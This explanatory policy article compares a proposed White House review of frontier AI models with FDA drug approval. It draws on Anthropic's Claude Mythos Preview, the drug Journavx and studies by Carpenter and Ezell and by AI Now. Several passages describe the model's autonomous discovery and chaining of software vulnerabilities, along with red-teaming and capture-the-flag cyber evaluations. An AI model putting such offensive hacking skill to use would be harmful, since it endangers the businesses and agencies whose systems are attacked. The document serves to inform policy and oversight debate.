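# Kevin Hassett's comparison of AI model review with FDA drug approval

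## What Hassett said and what prompted it

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president, told Fox Business that the Trump administration was considering requiring tests to show that some future AI models were safe before their release, as with new drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it, but no federal agency had comparable power over AI models. Hassett made the comparison in one sentence of the interview, and people argued over it for weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the idea, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz opposed it. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that left testing voluntary, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported.

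The dispute concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hassett mentioned an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use such an order only to exercise powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given, and Hassett did not say which power would let the government keep a private company's model off the market. Pre-release review means any government examination of a model before its public release, whether voluntary or compulsory, and much of the confusion after the interview was over which kind Hassett meant.

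### The wording of the interview

In the transcript in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), Hassett said the administration was "studying possibly an executive order" that would give everybody "a clear road map". He said future AI models that could "create vulnerabilities" would go through a process so that they are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

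Hassett first hedged with "studying", which describes a stage before any decision, and "possibly", which leaves open whether an order would come at all. He gave no date and described no draft. Still, this was more than the White House had been willing to confirm. Two days earlier, an official had called talk of potential executive orders "speculation", according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

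A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker break in, steal data or crash a machine. Taken literally, Hassett's phrase about vulnerabilities gets the mechanism slightly wrong, since the models that worried the White House mostly find flaws that programmers left years ago. He presumably meant that such a model creates openings for attackers. Either way, the phrase limits the process to models with a particular dangerous skill, so on a plain reading it would not cover a good translation model with little hacking ability.

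Hassett also named the harm he wanted testing to prevent, which was damage "to the American businesses or the American government". The person a drug might injure is usually the patient who takes it, but Hassett was thinking of third parties, the firms and agencies whose systems somebody else might attack with the model's help. He did not mention biased answers, lost jobs or AI systems escaping human control. In Nusca's *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* (2026), an issue of Fortune's technology newsletter, Sharon Goldman reports that the wider policy's new interest in testing likewise rested much more on immediate national security risks than on the ethical and existential worries prominent under President Biden.

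"Proven safe" is the most demanding part of the sentence. Taken literally, it means that a model would stay unreleased until the evidence for its safety was good enough, and any remaining doubt would count against the developer. But Hassett did not say who would judge the evidence or what would happen to a model that failed. Elsewhere in the interview he used a looser standard, saying that the government and companies were working to ensure that Anthropic's newest model had "been tested left and right" before its release. A model could meet that standard without being proven safe, for example if it went through every test anyone thought to run, showed alarming skills in several of them, and was still released with some safeguards.

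Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the interview, reports that it was unclear whether the order would make testing mandatory. Bloomberg asked the White House whether companies would need government approval before a release and got no immediate reply.

Some of the coverage made the plan sound larger than Hassett had. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that Hassett wanted every AI lab to go through a safety review before releasing a new model. The part about every lab has a basis. According to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, Hassett called it "really quite likely" that any testing under the order would eventually extend to all AI companies. "All AI companies" is Bloomberg's paraphrase, but it fits what he said next, that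 Mythos, the Anthropic model, was only the first of its kind and "it's incumbent on us to build a system". MeriTalk likewise reported that the order, or any other tool the White House chose, would probably apply to Mythos first.

The system Hassett described could apply to every company without requiring review of every model. OpenAI, for example, could still release most of its products without review, as long as they lacked the dangerous skill.

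In the remarks that Bloomberg, Politico and Federal News Network quoted, Hassett compared a model to a drug but did not propose a new regulator. "FDA for AI" soon became the usual label, and it suggests a new agency with its own building and staff. Hassett praised the work of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who was coordinating the government's response to Mythos. Journalists, not Hassett, named a likely reviewer, a small testing office that already existed inside the Commerce Department.

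### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available because of the model's skill at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

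Anthropic gave three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many applications use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

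*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing was that Mythos could both turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and assemble the blocks into a complete attack. Human specialists can do this, but there are few of them and the work is slow. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, while the head of the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities said Mythos could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities.

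These figures come from Anthropic, which built the model, and in April outsiders could check only some of them. Maintainers had already patched the three flaws above. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company show later what it knew at the time without giving attackers the details now. Outside testing soon provided evidence that the skill was real and not unique to Anthropic's model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end, according to The Tribune.

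By April, Anthropic had itself decided that Mythos was too risky for general sale. It instead gave access to a group of large technology and financial companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

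Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that when Anthropic planned to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials were therefore already trying to influence who got a model and when, with no published procedure for doing so. Hassett's talk of a "road map" makes more sense in that context, because developers would at least know in advance what the government would ask of them.

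### The news of 4 and 5 May

This was a sharp turn for the administration. On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which asked developers to run safety evaluations, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). As late as 20 March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws it thought too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

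The first public sign of change came on Monday 4 May, when the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an executive order on vetting new models. The order would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight, and the options included a formal government review. The week before, White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans.

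Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026) quotes the Times as reporting that some officials wanted a system that gave the government first access to new models but "would not block their release". Such a system would give the government useful time to prepare, but the developer would not have to prove anything, because the government could not refuse a model as the FDA can refuse a drug. Two days after the Times report, Hassett pointed to the stronger, FDA-style system while at least part of the administration was working on the weaker one.

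According to the Times, the White House wanted both to avoid the political damage of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack and to learn whether new models had abilities that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use. Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) adds that officials were discussing a role for the intelligence agencies in assessing models before release, partly so that the agencies could study and exploit the tools before Russia and China learned of them. Drug regulators do not review drugs to find abilities the government can use. An intelligence agency gains more from early access to a model that is more powerful as a weapon, whatever the tests show about its safety for the public.

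On Tuesday 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models by agreement with their developers, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for pre-deployment evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and other research. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported.

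CAISI had done 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, but it was a very small office for the job reporters were now describing. Federal News Network cites a brief by the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, that put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. The institute called the centre "chronically underfunded" and wanted Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. The agreements that let the government examine models were also voluntary for developers, and did not make a model's release depend on the result.

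### First responses from the White House and its allies

Hassett spoke on Wednesday morning. That night Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, published a post on X that most readers took as a correction. She wrote that on AI and cyber security, the president and the administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported the line within hours. Wiles also wrote that the White House would support an effort that "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" to deploy powerful technologies safely. She had opened the account the week before, and this was its fourth post.

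Wiles did not mention Hassett, the FDA or testing. Read strictly, the post allows a good deal of pre-release review, provided that companies lead it. But it fits badly with a system in which officials decide when a product may go on sale, because those officials do pick winners, at least for a while. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from several AI companies, told Politico that if one competitor got approval and another had to wait weeks or months, the difference in market access could be very large.

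On Thursday a senior White House official went further and told Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit". The official said the administration wanted "partnership" with companies and that only a small minority inside it were intent on regulation. The complaint is only partly fair. Some retellings omitted the word "possibly" and the fact that Hassett was referring only to models that create vulnerabilities. But he sounded more committed in the rest of the interview, where he said that he and his colleagues were working "almost full time" on building a system. The anonymous officials were probably describing a real disagreement within the White House more than a misunderstanding by the press.

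Companies were not sure what to believe. In Politico's *White House's 'lack of organization' has AI lobbyists fretting* (2026), one lobbyist said that Wiles's post gave "a degree of comfort" but that the White House's goal was still unclear. Three lobbyists said they had no objection to the government examining new models but did object to a compulsory system.

The most direct rejection came from David Sacks, who said on the same channel days after Hassett's interview that an FDA for AI "would be solving a problem I don't think we have" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). Sacks, an investor, had been the White House's "AI czar" and its leading advocate of deregulation until late March. Wiles and Bessent then took over much of the role, and Tech Brew (2026) describes both as more security-minded than Sacks. Sacks kept a formal link to the White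 House as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

Sacks argued that models like Mythos discover flaws and do not create them. "The bugs are already in the code", he had written on X, according to The Tribune. He predicted that other developers, including Chinese ones, would have models with the same skills within about six months. An American rule about releases would not bind those developers, he argued, so it could not remove the danger. He said it would help to "harden our systems", which means using AI to scan existing software and patch the flaws before anyone exploits them.

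Anthropic agreed with much of this. It also predicted that such skills would spread within a year, and it had limited its release solely to allow time for patching. But limiting the release also delayed public access, so companies with early access could repair their software in relative safety before attackers had the model. Hardening American systems and holding back an American model can therefore be parts of one plan, at least until a rival catches up. The six-month forecast mainly limits how long a delay is useful. Anthropic chose to delay, but Sacks's argument does not cover a developer that reaches the same capability and wants to release at once, which is the case where a power to refuse would matter most.

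## How the FDA approves a drug

The FDA's power to refuse new drugs rests on one sentence of federal law. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application for it is in effect. The agency can therefore keep a drug off the market without proving that it does harm. This is approval regulation, in which a maker may not sell a product until it has run required tests and a regulator has accepted the results.

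Journavx, a painkiller from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, went through the whole process. The drug, also called suzetrigine, blocks pain signals in the nerves before they reach the brain. The FDA approved it in January 2025 as the first of a new class of non-opioid painkillers.

### Two disasters and two legal standards

In 1938, Congress first required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The year before, an American company had sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Under the 1938 law, a company's application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

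The second standard came after thalidomide, a sedative taken during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had used the 1938 standard to keep the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more safety data. Alarm over the birth defects still helped to pass a wider reform in 1962, when Congress ended approval by default and required makers to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

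The test for effectiveness is "substantial evidence". According to the Fourth Circuit appeals court in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), this means "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The results must allow such experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug will do what its label claims. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so a doctor's impression that patients improved is not enough. Congress also applied the new test to many drugs already on sale. According to a Supreme Court case summary on FindLaw, drugs cleared before 1962 counted as approved, but their makers had two years to produce the evidence.

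Both standards put the burden of proof on the maker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse a drug if there is too little information to determine whether it is safe for the use proposed on its label, even without any sign that it is dangerous.

### Before the first human dose

A company first pays for laboratory and animal tests, which it runs itself or contracts out. Researchers use these tests to check for toxic effects and to help set the first human dose. Some also provide evidence that researchers could not ethically gather from human volunteers. For example, The Medical Letter, a journal that reviews medicines, reports that pregnant rats lost more fetuses when their exposure to suzetrigine was 2.2 times the level that the maximum human dose produces. There were no data from pregnant women. If a drug is dropped at this stage, it is usually the company that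 drops it, because the results are poor or the likely sales do not justify the cost.

To test the drug in people, the company must file an investigational new drug application. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients about clinical research, the application contains the animal results, manufacturing information, detailed trial plans and information about the doctors who will run the trials. The FDA has 30 days to review it. The agency can impose a clinical hold, which blocks or stops a trial, if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified or the application doesn't give enough information about the risks.

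The FDA describes holds as rare. *Patients and Families First*, a Senate HELP Committee paper on reforming the agency, reports that holds from the FDA centre for vaccines and gene therapies rose markedly over five years. Companies also told the committee that officials had urged them on day 29 of the 30-day review to withdraw their applications, with little explanation.

### Three phases of trials

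The company designs and pays for the trials, and doctors at hospitals and clinics run them. The trial sizes and lengths in the table are the FDA's typical figures. The success rates come from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, in which the pharmaceutical data company Norstella analyzed trials from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Typical participants | Typical length | Main question | Share that succeed |
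|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose can people tolerate? | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Which dose looks promising, and what are its side effects? | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug work, and what rarer harms appear? | 55% |
| FDA review | None | 6 or 10 months after a 60-day check | Does the evidence meet the legal standards? | 92%, some after a second attempt |

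Early studies of suzetrigine included healthy volunteers. *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* describes how some took it with other medicines, such as the heart drug digoxin, so that researchers could see whether one drug changed the level of the other in the body.

In phase 2, Vertex tested different doses on patients recovering from a tummy tuck or bunion surgery. *Beyond Opioids*, a review of the drug, reports that only the highest dose relieved pain significantly more than a placebo, a dummy pill. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate of the three phases because it is often the first real test of whether a drug has any effect on the disease.

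Vertex tested the high dose in two phase 3 trials, one with 1,118 tummy-tuck patients and the other with 1,073 bunion patients. Researchers randomly assigned patients to suzetrigine, a placebo or a standard opioid combination, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 at set times over 48 hours, and the researchers added up the improvement, weighted by time. *Suzetrigine*, another review, reports an advantage over placebo of 48.4 in the first trial and 29.3 in the second. Dividing by 48 hours gives an average advantage of about one point on the pain scale after a tummy tuck and 0.6 points after bunion surgery.

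These effects are modest, but the trials left little doubt that they were real. In the legal standard, "substantial" describes the quality of the evidence and sets no minimum size for the benefit. Vertex also did not have to show that suzetrigine worked better than the existing treatment. According to *From ion channel biology to clinical practice*, suzetrigine did not relieve pain significantly better than the opioid combination, though fewer patients taking suzetrigine had nausea or vomiting.

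### The application and the review

After phase 3, the company submits a new drug application with full reports of its studies. According to the FDA's guide, a company needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials before it files. It must also pay a fee. For an application with clinical data, the fee is $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Research!America's *PDUFA Fact Sheet* (2022) reports that such fees supplied 46 percent of the agency's total budget in 2021.

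In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to review a drug, and more than 70 percent of new medicines went on sale abroad first, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted performance goals for review speed. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years. The next version, now before Congress, would keep the current timelines, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that an agency funded by the companies it reviews may come to depend on them.

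The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets the current deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The agency first has 60 days to check that an application is complete, and it can refuse to file an incomplete one. It then aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Including the 60-day check, the goals are about 12 and eight months. The FDA can extend a deadline once per review cycle, usually by three months, if the company submits major new data. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug still can't be sold until it is approved.

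A review team includes doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists. They go through the company's data, may have the factories inspected and sometimes consult an outside advisory committee. The FDA seldom runs trials of its own. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Vertex's blockbuster-in-waiting painkiller suzetrigine set for FDA review next year* reports that Vertex got permission in April 2024 to submit its application in parts. In July the FDA accepted the application for priority review and set a decision date of 30 January 2025, which it met.

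When the evidence falls short, the agency sends a "complete response letter" that explains why. The company can supply what is missing and apply again, or dispute the decision. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 19 such letters in 2025, for 18 novel drugs. The agency began publishing the letters in September 2025. The Senate committee found that appeals are slow and expensive, so companies often give in. Companies also complained of a "reviewer lottery", in which FDA teams differ widely in the tests they demand under the same law.

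### What approval means

The FDA approved Journavx for moderate to severe acute pain in adults, but not for chronic pain or for children. The approved label states the drug's use, dose and known risks. The FDA listed itching, muscle spasms and rash among the most common side effects. Patients must not take the drug with certain medicines that slow its breakdown in the body. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the company may not advertise it for those uses.

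Hassett's phrase "proven safe" is a loose description of an FDA-approved drug. Reviewers ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. The answer depends on the disease, so they may accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would reject in a headache pill. The phrase also leaves out effectiveness, which the law requires along with safety and which is the reason for accepting any risk.

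Trials can also miss rare harms. The safety data for Journavx came mainly from 874 trial participants, with supporting data from another 256. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a group of 1,130 people would have only about an 11 percent chance of including one case. Such harms usually appear after approval, once many more people take the drug.

For this reason the process continues after a product goes on sale with post-market surveillance, or monitoring for harm. Companies must report side effects they learn of, and doctors and patients can also send reports. In 2026 the FDA combined its reporting systems, previously spread over seven platforms, into one, according to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly* (2026). The agency can also require further studies at the company's expense, or approve a risky drug on condition that only certain doctors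 or pharmacies supply it.

Under the amended 1938 Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the government must withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe for its approved use, after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. AI Now considers the FDA much weaker after approval than before it. Companies have a strong incentive to cooperate while they are seeking permission to sell a drug, but can gain from delay once they have it. Doctors and insurers provide another check, since they can decline to prescribe or pay for a drug they doubt.

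### Years of trials, months of review

The FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Of the 46, it met its deadline for 44 and approved 39 without sending the company back for more information. Seventy percent of the 2025 drugs reached the United States before any other country, roughly the reverse of the late 1980s, when most new drugs reached other countries first.

Multiplying the four success rates in the table shows that 6.7 percent of programmes entering phase 1 end in approval. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports that this figure, drawn from 10,954 programmes, was 7.9 percent three years earlier. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found a higher rate of 14.3 percent, but they studied only 18 large companies and counted a drug as a success if it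 won approval for any use. The larger dataset counts each pairing of a drug and a disease separately, so a drug that works for one disease and fails in two others adds one success and two failures.

Most drugs fail in trials, before the FDA reviews an application to sell them. The review still influences which drugs companies pursue. They know what evidence the agency will demand, and they drop many weak candidates because they expect a refusal.

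Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Schuhmacher and colleagues put the whole path from first idea to launch at 14 years on average. A standard FDA review takes about one of those years. Enrolling patients alone took longer, with a median of more than 16 months per trial in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026).

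The burden of regulation includes the trials as well as the review. Companies run large phase 3 trials mainly because the law requires the evidence, and critics who attribute deaths to slow approvals include the time spent on those trials. The trials are also expensive. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average development cost of $704 million per new drug, with estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion. The company pays this before earning anything from sales.

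### Faster routes

In 2025, 33 of the 46 novel drugs went through at least one of the FDA's four expedited programmes for serious conditions. Journavx went through three: priority review, which shortens the FDA's own review, and fast track and breakthrough therapy, which give companies more contact with reviewers during development.

The fourth programme, accelerated approval, lets the FDA approve a drug for its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then confirms the benefit after the drug is on sale. The FDA created the programme in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. Vanrafia, for example, won approval in 2025 because it reduces protein in the urine of patients with a kidney disease. This suggests, but does not establish, that the drug slows kidney damage. Eleven of the 46 drugs took this route. Some companies were slow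 to finish the follow-up studies, and the FDA found it laborious to withdraw drugs that failed them, so Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2022.

Emergency use authorization goes further by letting companies supply unapproved products while a government emergency declaration is in effect. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This is a much lower standard than substantial evidence. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached Americans this way in December 2020, after large trials but before full approval.

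The newest route is the national priority voucher, which Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced in June 2025. The FDA gives vouchers to drugs that serve one of five national health priorities and promises to review them in one to two months. The first approval under the programme, in 2025, was for the relaunch of an existing antibiotic, so it showed little about how well reviewers can judge a new drug at that speed. The FDA had already worked that fast in 1996, when it approved the HIV drug Crixivan in 42 days.

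Patti Zettler, a law professor and former deputy general counsel at the US health department, describes the criticisms in *Beyond Psychedelics*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Congress created the FDA's other voucher programmes by statute, but the agency announced this one on its website. The agency also gave political appointees a new role in initial approval decisions, and the programme's vague criteria leave room for favouritism. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to issue vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the agency issued three about a week later. The vouchers let officials choose which companies get an answer first, but they do not change the legal standard for approval.

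### The working parts

Drug approval depends on seven parts:

1. A legal ban on sale without approval. Selling an unapproved new drug is illegal even if it harms nobody.
2. A burden of proof on the maker. The FDA can refuse a drug because evidence is missing, without showing that the drug is dangerous.
3. Required trials. The maker pays for them, and the FDA can stop them to protect the participants.
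4. A public standard. The law states in advance that a drug must be safe for the use on its label and that substantial evidence must support its effectiveness.
5. A review deadline. The FDA aims to decide within 10 months, or six for priority drugs, after a 60-day check.
6. Reasons and appeal. The FDA explains a refusal in writing, and the maker can answer it, apply again or dispute it.
7. Monitoring after sale, with power to withdraw approval. The FDA collects reports of harm and can end a drug's approval after offering the maker a hearing.

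## What it would take to prove an AI model safe

Vertex had to show that Journavx relieved acute pain in adults at the dose on its label, not that the drug was safe for every person and purpose. A general-purpose AI model has no such label. People use the same model to draft contracts, explain homework and look for flaws in software, and its developer cannot list in advance everything they will ask of it. A regulator would have to decide what such a model should be safe for before anyone could prove it safe.

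### The parts of a drug trial

A drug trial tests a drug for a stated use. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI systems seldom make specific claims that a tester could check. A developer could label a model "for help with programming", for example, but customers would still use it for other things. Doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, but they are trained professionals who are accountable for that choice.

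The closest equivalent to a drug's dose is the amount of computing a model may use on a task. Testers measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model's hacking ability rises with its token budget, much as a drug usually becomes more toxic at higher doses. Vertex could test the highest dose on the label and stop there, but an attacker with more money than a model's testers can buy more tokens or run many copies of the model at once.

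Vertex could recruit the kind of patients who would later take its drug. Anyone with an account may use an AI model, and the third parties Hassett had in mind may never have used it. AI Now makes a similar point about employers and banks that use AI to judge applicants. Researchers cannot enrol a sample of future victims or let a model attack real hospitals to measure the damage.

For a comparison group, researchers would need to know what the same people could do without the model. They might give one group of testers the model and another only the existing tools, then compare how far each got. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did not measure how much models helped human attackers in its latest cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The comparison also changes over time. A model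 that looked alarming in April could look ordinary by November, because releasing it adds less danger once a rival's model has the same skill.

The outcome measured in the Journavx trials was a pain score. FDA staff and drug makers agree on such measures beforehand. Cyber testers usually record whether a model broke into a simulated network. That result works like a surrogate endpoint in that it plausibly predicts real harm, but nobody has measured how well. AI Now also criticises AI policy for studying the risks of AI systems and neglecting whether they do any good. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, and a regulator that measured only a model's dangers could not do the same.

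### Carpenter and Ezell on approval regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the fullest study of the comparison, appeared two years before Hassett's interview and examined whether approval regulation could work for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar, had earlier written a history of the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation covers permission for any later step, not only sale, as long as the regulator bases its decision on tests it required the firm to run.

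By definition, approval regulation requires both tests and the power to veto a release. Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report certain test results, but no release depended on them, so it was not approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other. Firms run more tests because the regulator demands more evidence than they would otherwise gather. They also have reason to keep the regulator's trust, because most of their future profit depends on products it has yet to approve. This incentive might be strong in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

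Drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows how to measure the main risks, can see whether tests took place, and has help in catching unapproved sales. Carpenter and Ezell group the difficulties for AI into scope, observability and enforceability.

A regulator has to decide what it is approving and whom it regulates. Patients take the same molecule that the trial volunteers took, but customers can alter an AI model. They can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or build it into a larger program (a scaffold) that lets it use tools and try again after a failure. Both can change how dangerous the model is, and both make the evidence harder to interpret. Reports from thousands of patients about one drug can be pooled, but reports about a thousand altered versions of a model may not describe any one of them well.

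A company other than the developer may also offer a model to the public, with its own safeguards but too little information to test them properly. A rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves could copy an unreleased model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run.

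Observability covers both the risks and the tests. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and long research lets reviewers estimate how often and how badly a drug will damage it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet make such estimates for the harms of frontier AI, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws, tends to cover scenarios people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

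Regulators who require a test also have to make sure that it happens. The FDA struggles with this after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Close oversight of banks takes a large staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI had a staff of about 30 when Hassett spoke.

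Insurers and doctors greatly help the FDA enforce its rules by shunning unapproved drugs. An AI developer could train a model without announcing it, or do so in a country with looser rules. Frontier training needs so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could notice and report it, but this safeguard weakens as training gets cheaper. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that having similar rules across countries would matter far more for AI than for drugs, since harm from a model could spread quickly across borders.

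They do not consider any of this permanent. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale but gave it no veto over new ones. The government gained that veto in 1938, after pharmacology and statistics had advanced enough to support it. AI rules could develop in the same order. Developers would first register models and report incidents, and regulators would use what they learned to settle on standard tests. A veto would become workable once regulators could measure the main dangers in an agreed way, observe what the companies were doing internally, and detect anyone who ignored the rules. It would be more workable if a few firms continued to dominate the field.

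Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness. Drug law advanced through disasters that killed or injured many people but left the country able to respond. If the worst predictions about AI are right, the first disaster might leave little chance to learn from it.

### Finished products and the models beneath them

AI Now came to a similar view the same year, after bringing together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It found that the FDA's approach applies best to finished applications. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays has a stated use and a defined group of patients, and doctors can check its answers. The FDA already oversees some such programs as medical devices.

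The approach suits base models, the general models that other companies build applications on, much less well, because testers cannot know all the ways they will be used. For base models, AI Now pointed to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. AI Now also wanted developers to document each base model, including its training data, so that companies building on it could test their own products.

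This is sensible advice for a hospital buying software, but it offers little protection against the danger that worried Hassett. Claude Mythos's hacking skill comes from the base model, so a regulator could approve many applications built on Mythos, each safe for its stated purpose, without learning anything about what an attacker could do with the model itself.

AI Now's other finding, that approval forces companies to produce information, does apply to base models. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies now choose most of their own tests and measures, and red-teaming looks only for weaknesses, so outsiders learn little about whether a system works as advertised. Even a regulator that rarely refused a model could leave the public much better informed. But it could not publish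 everything, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would also help attackers.

### How a cyber evaluation works

Hacking is easier to test than most dangers because testers can check whether the model obtained the protected data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, which the institute ran in the spring of 2026.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the tasks AISI rates as expert level. Mythos succeeded on them 73 percent of the time. Each task tests a particular skill, so a high score does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack.

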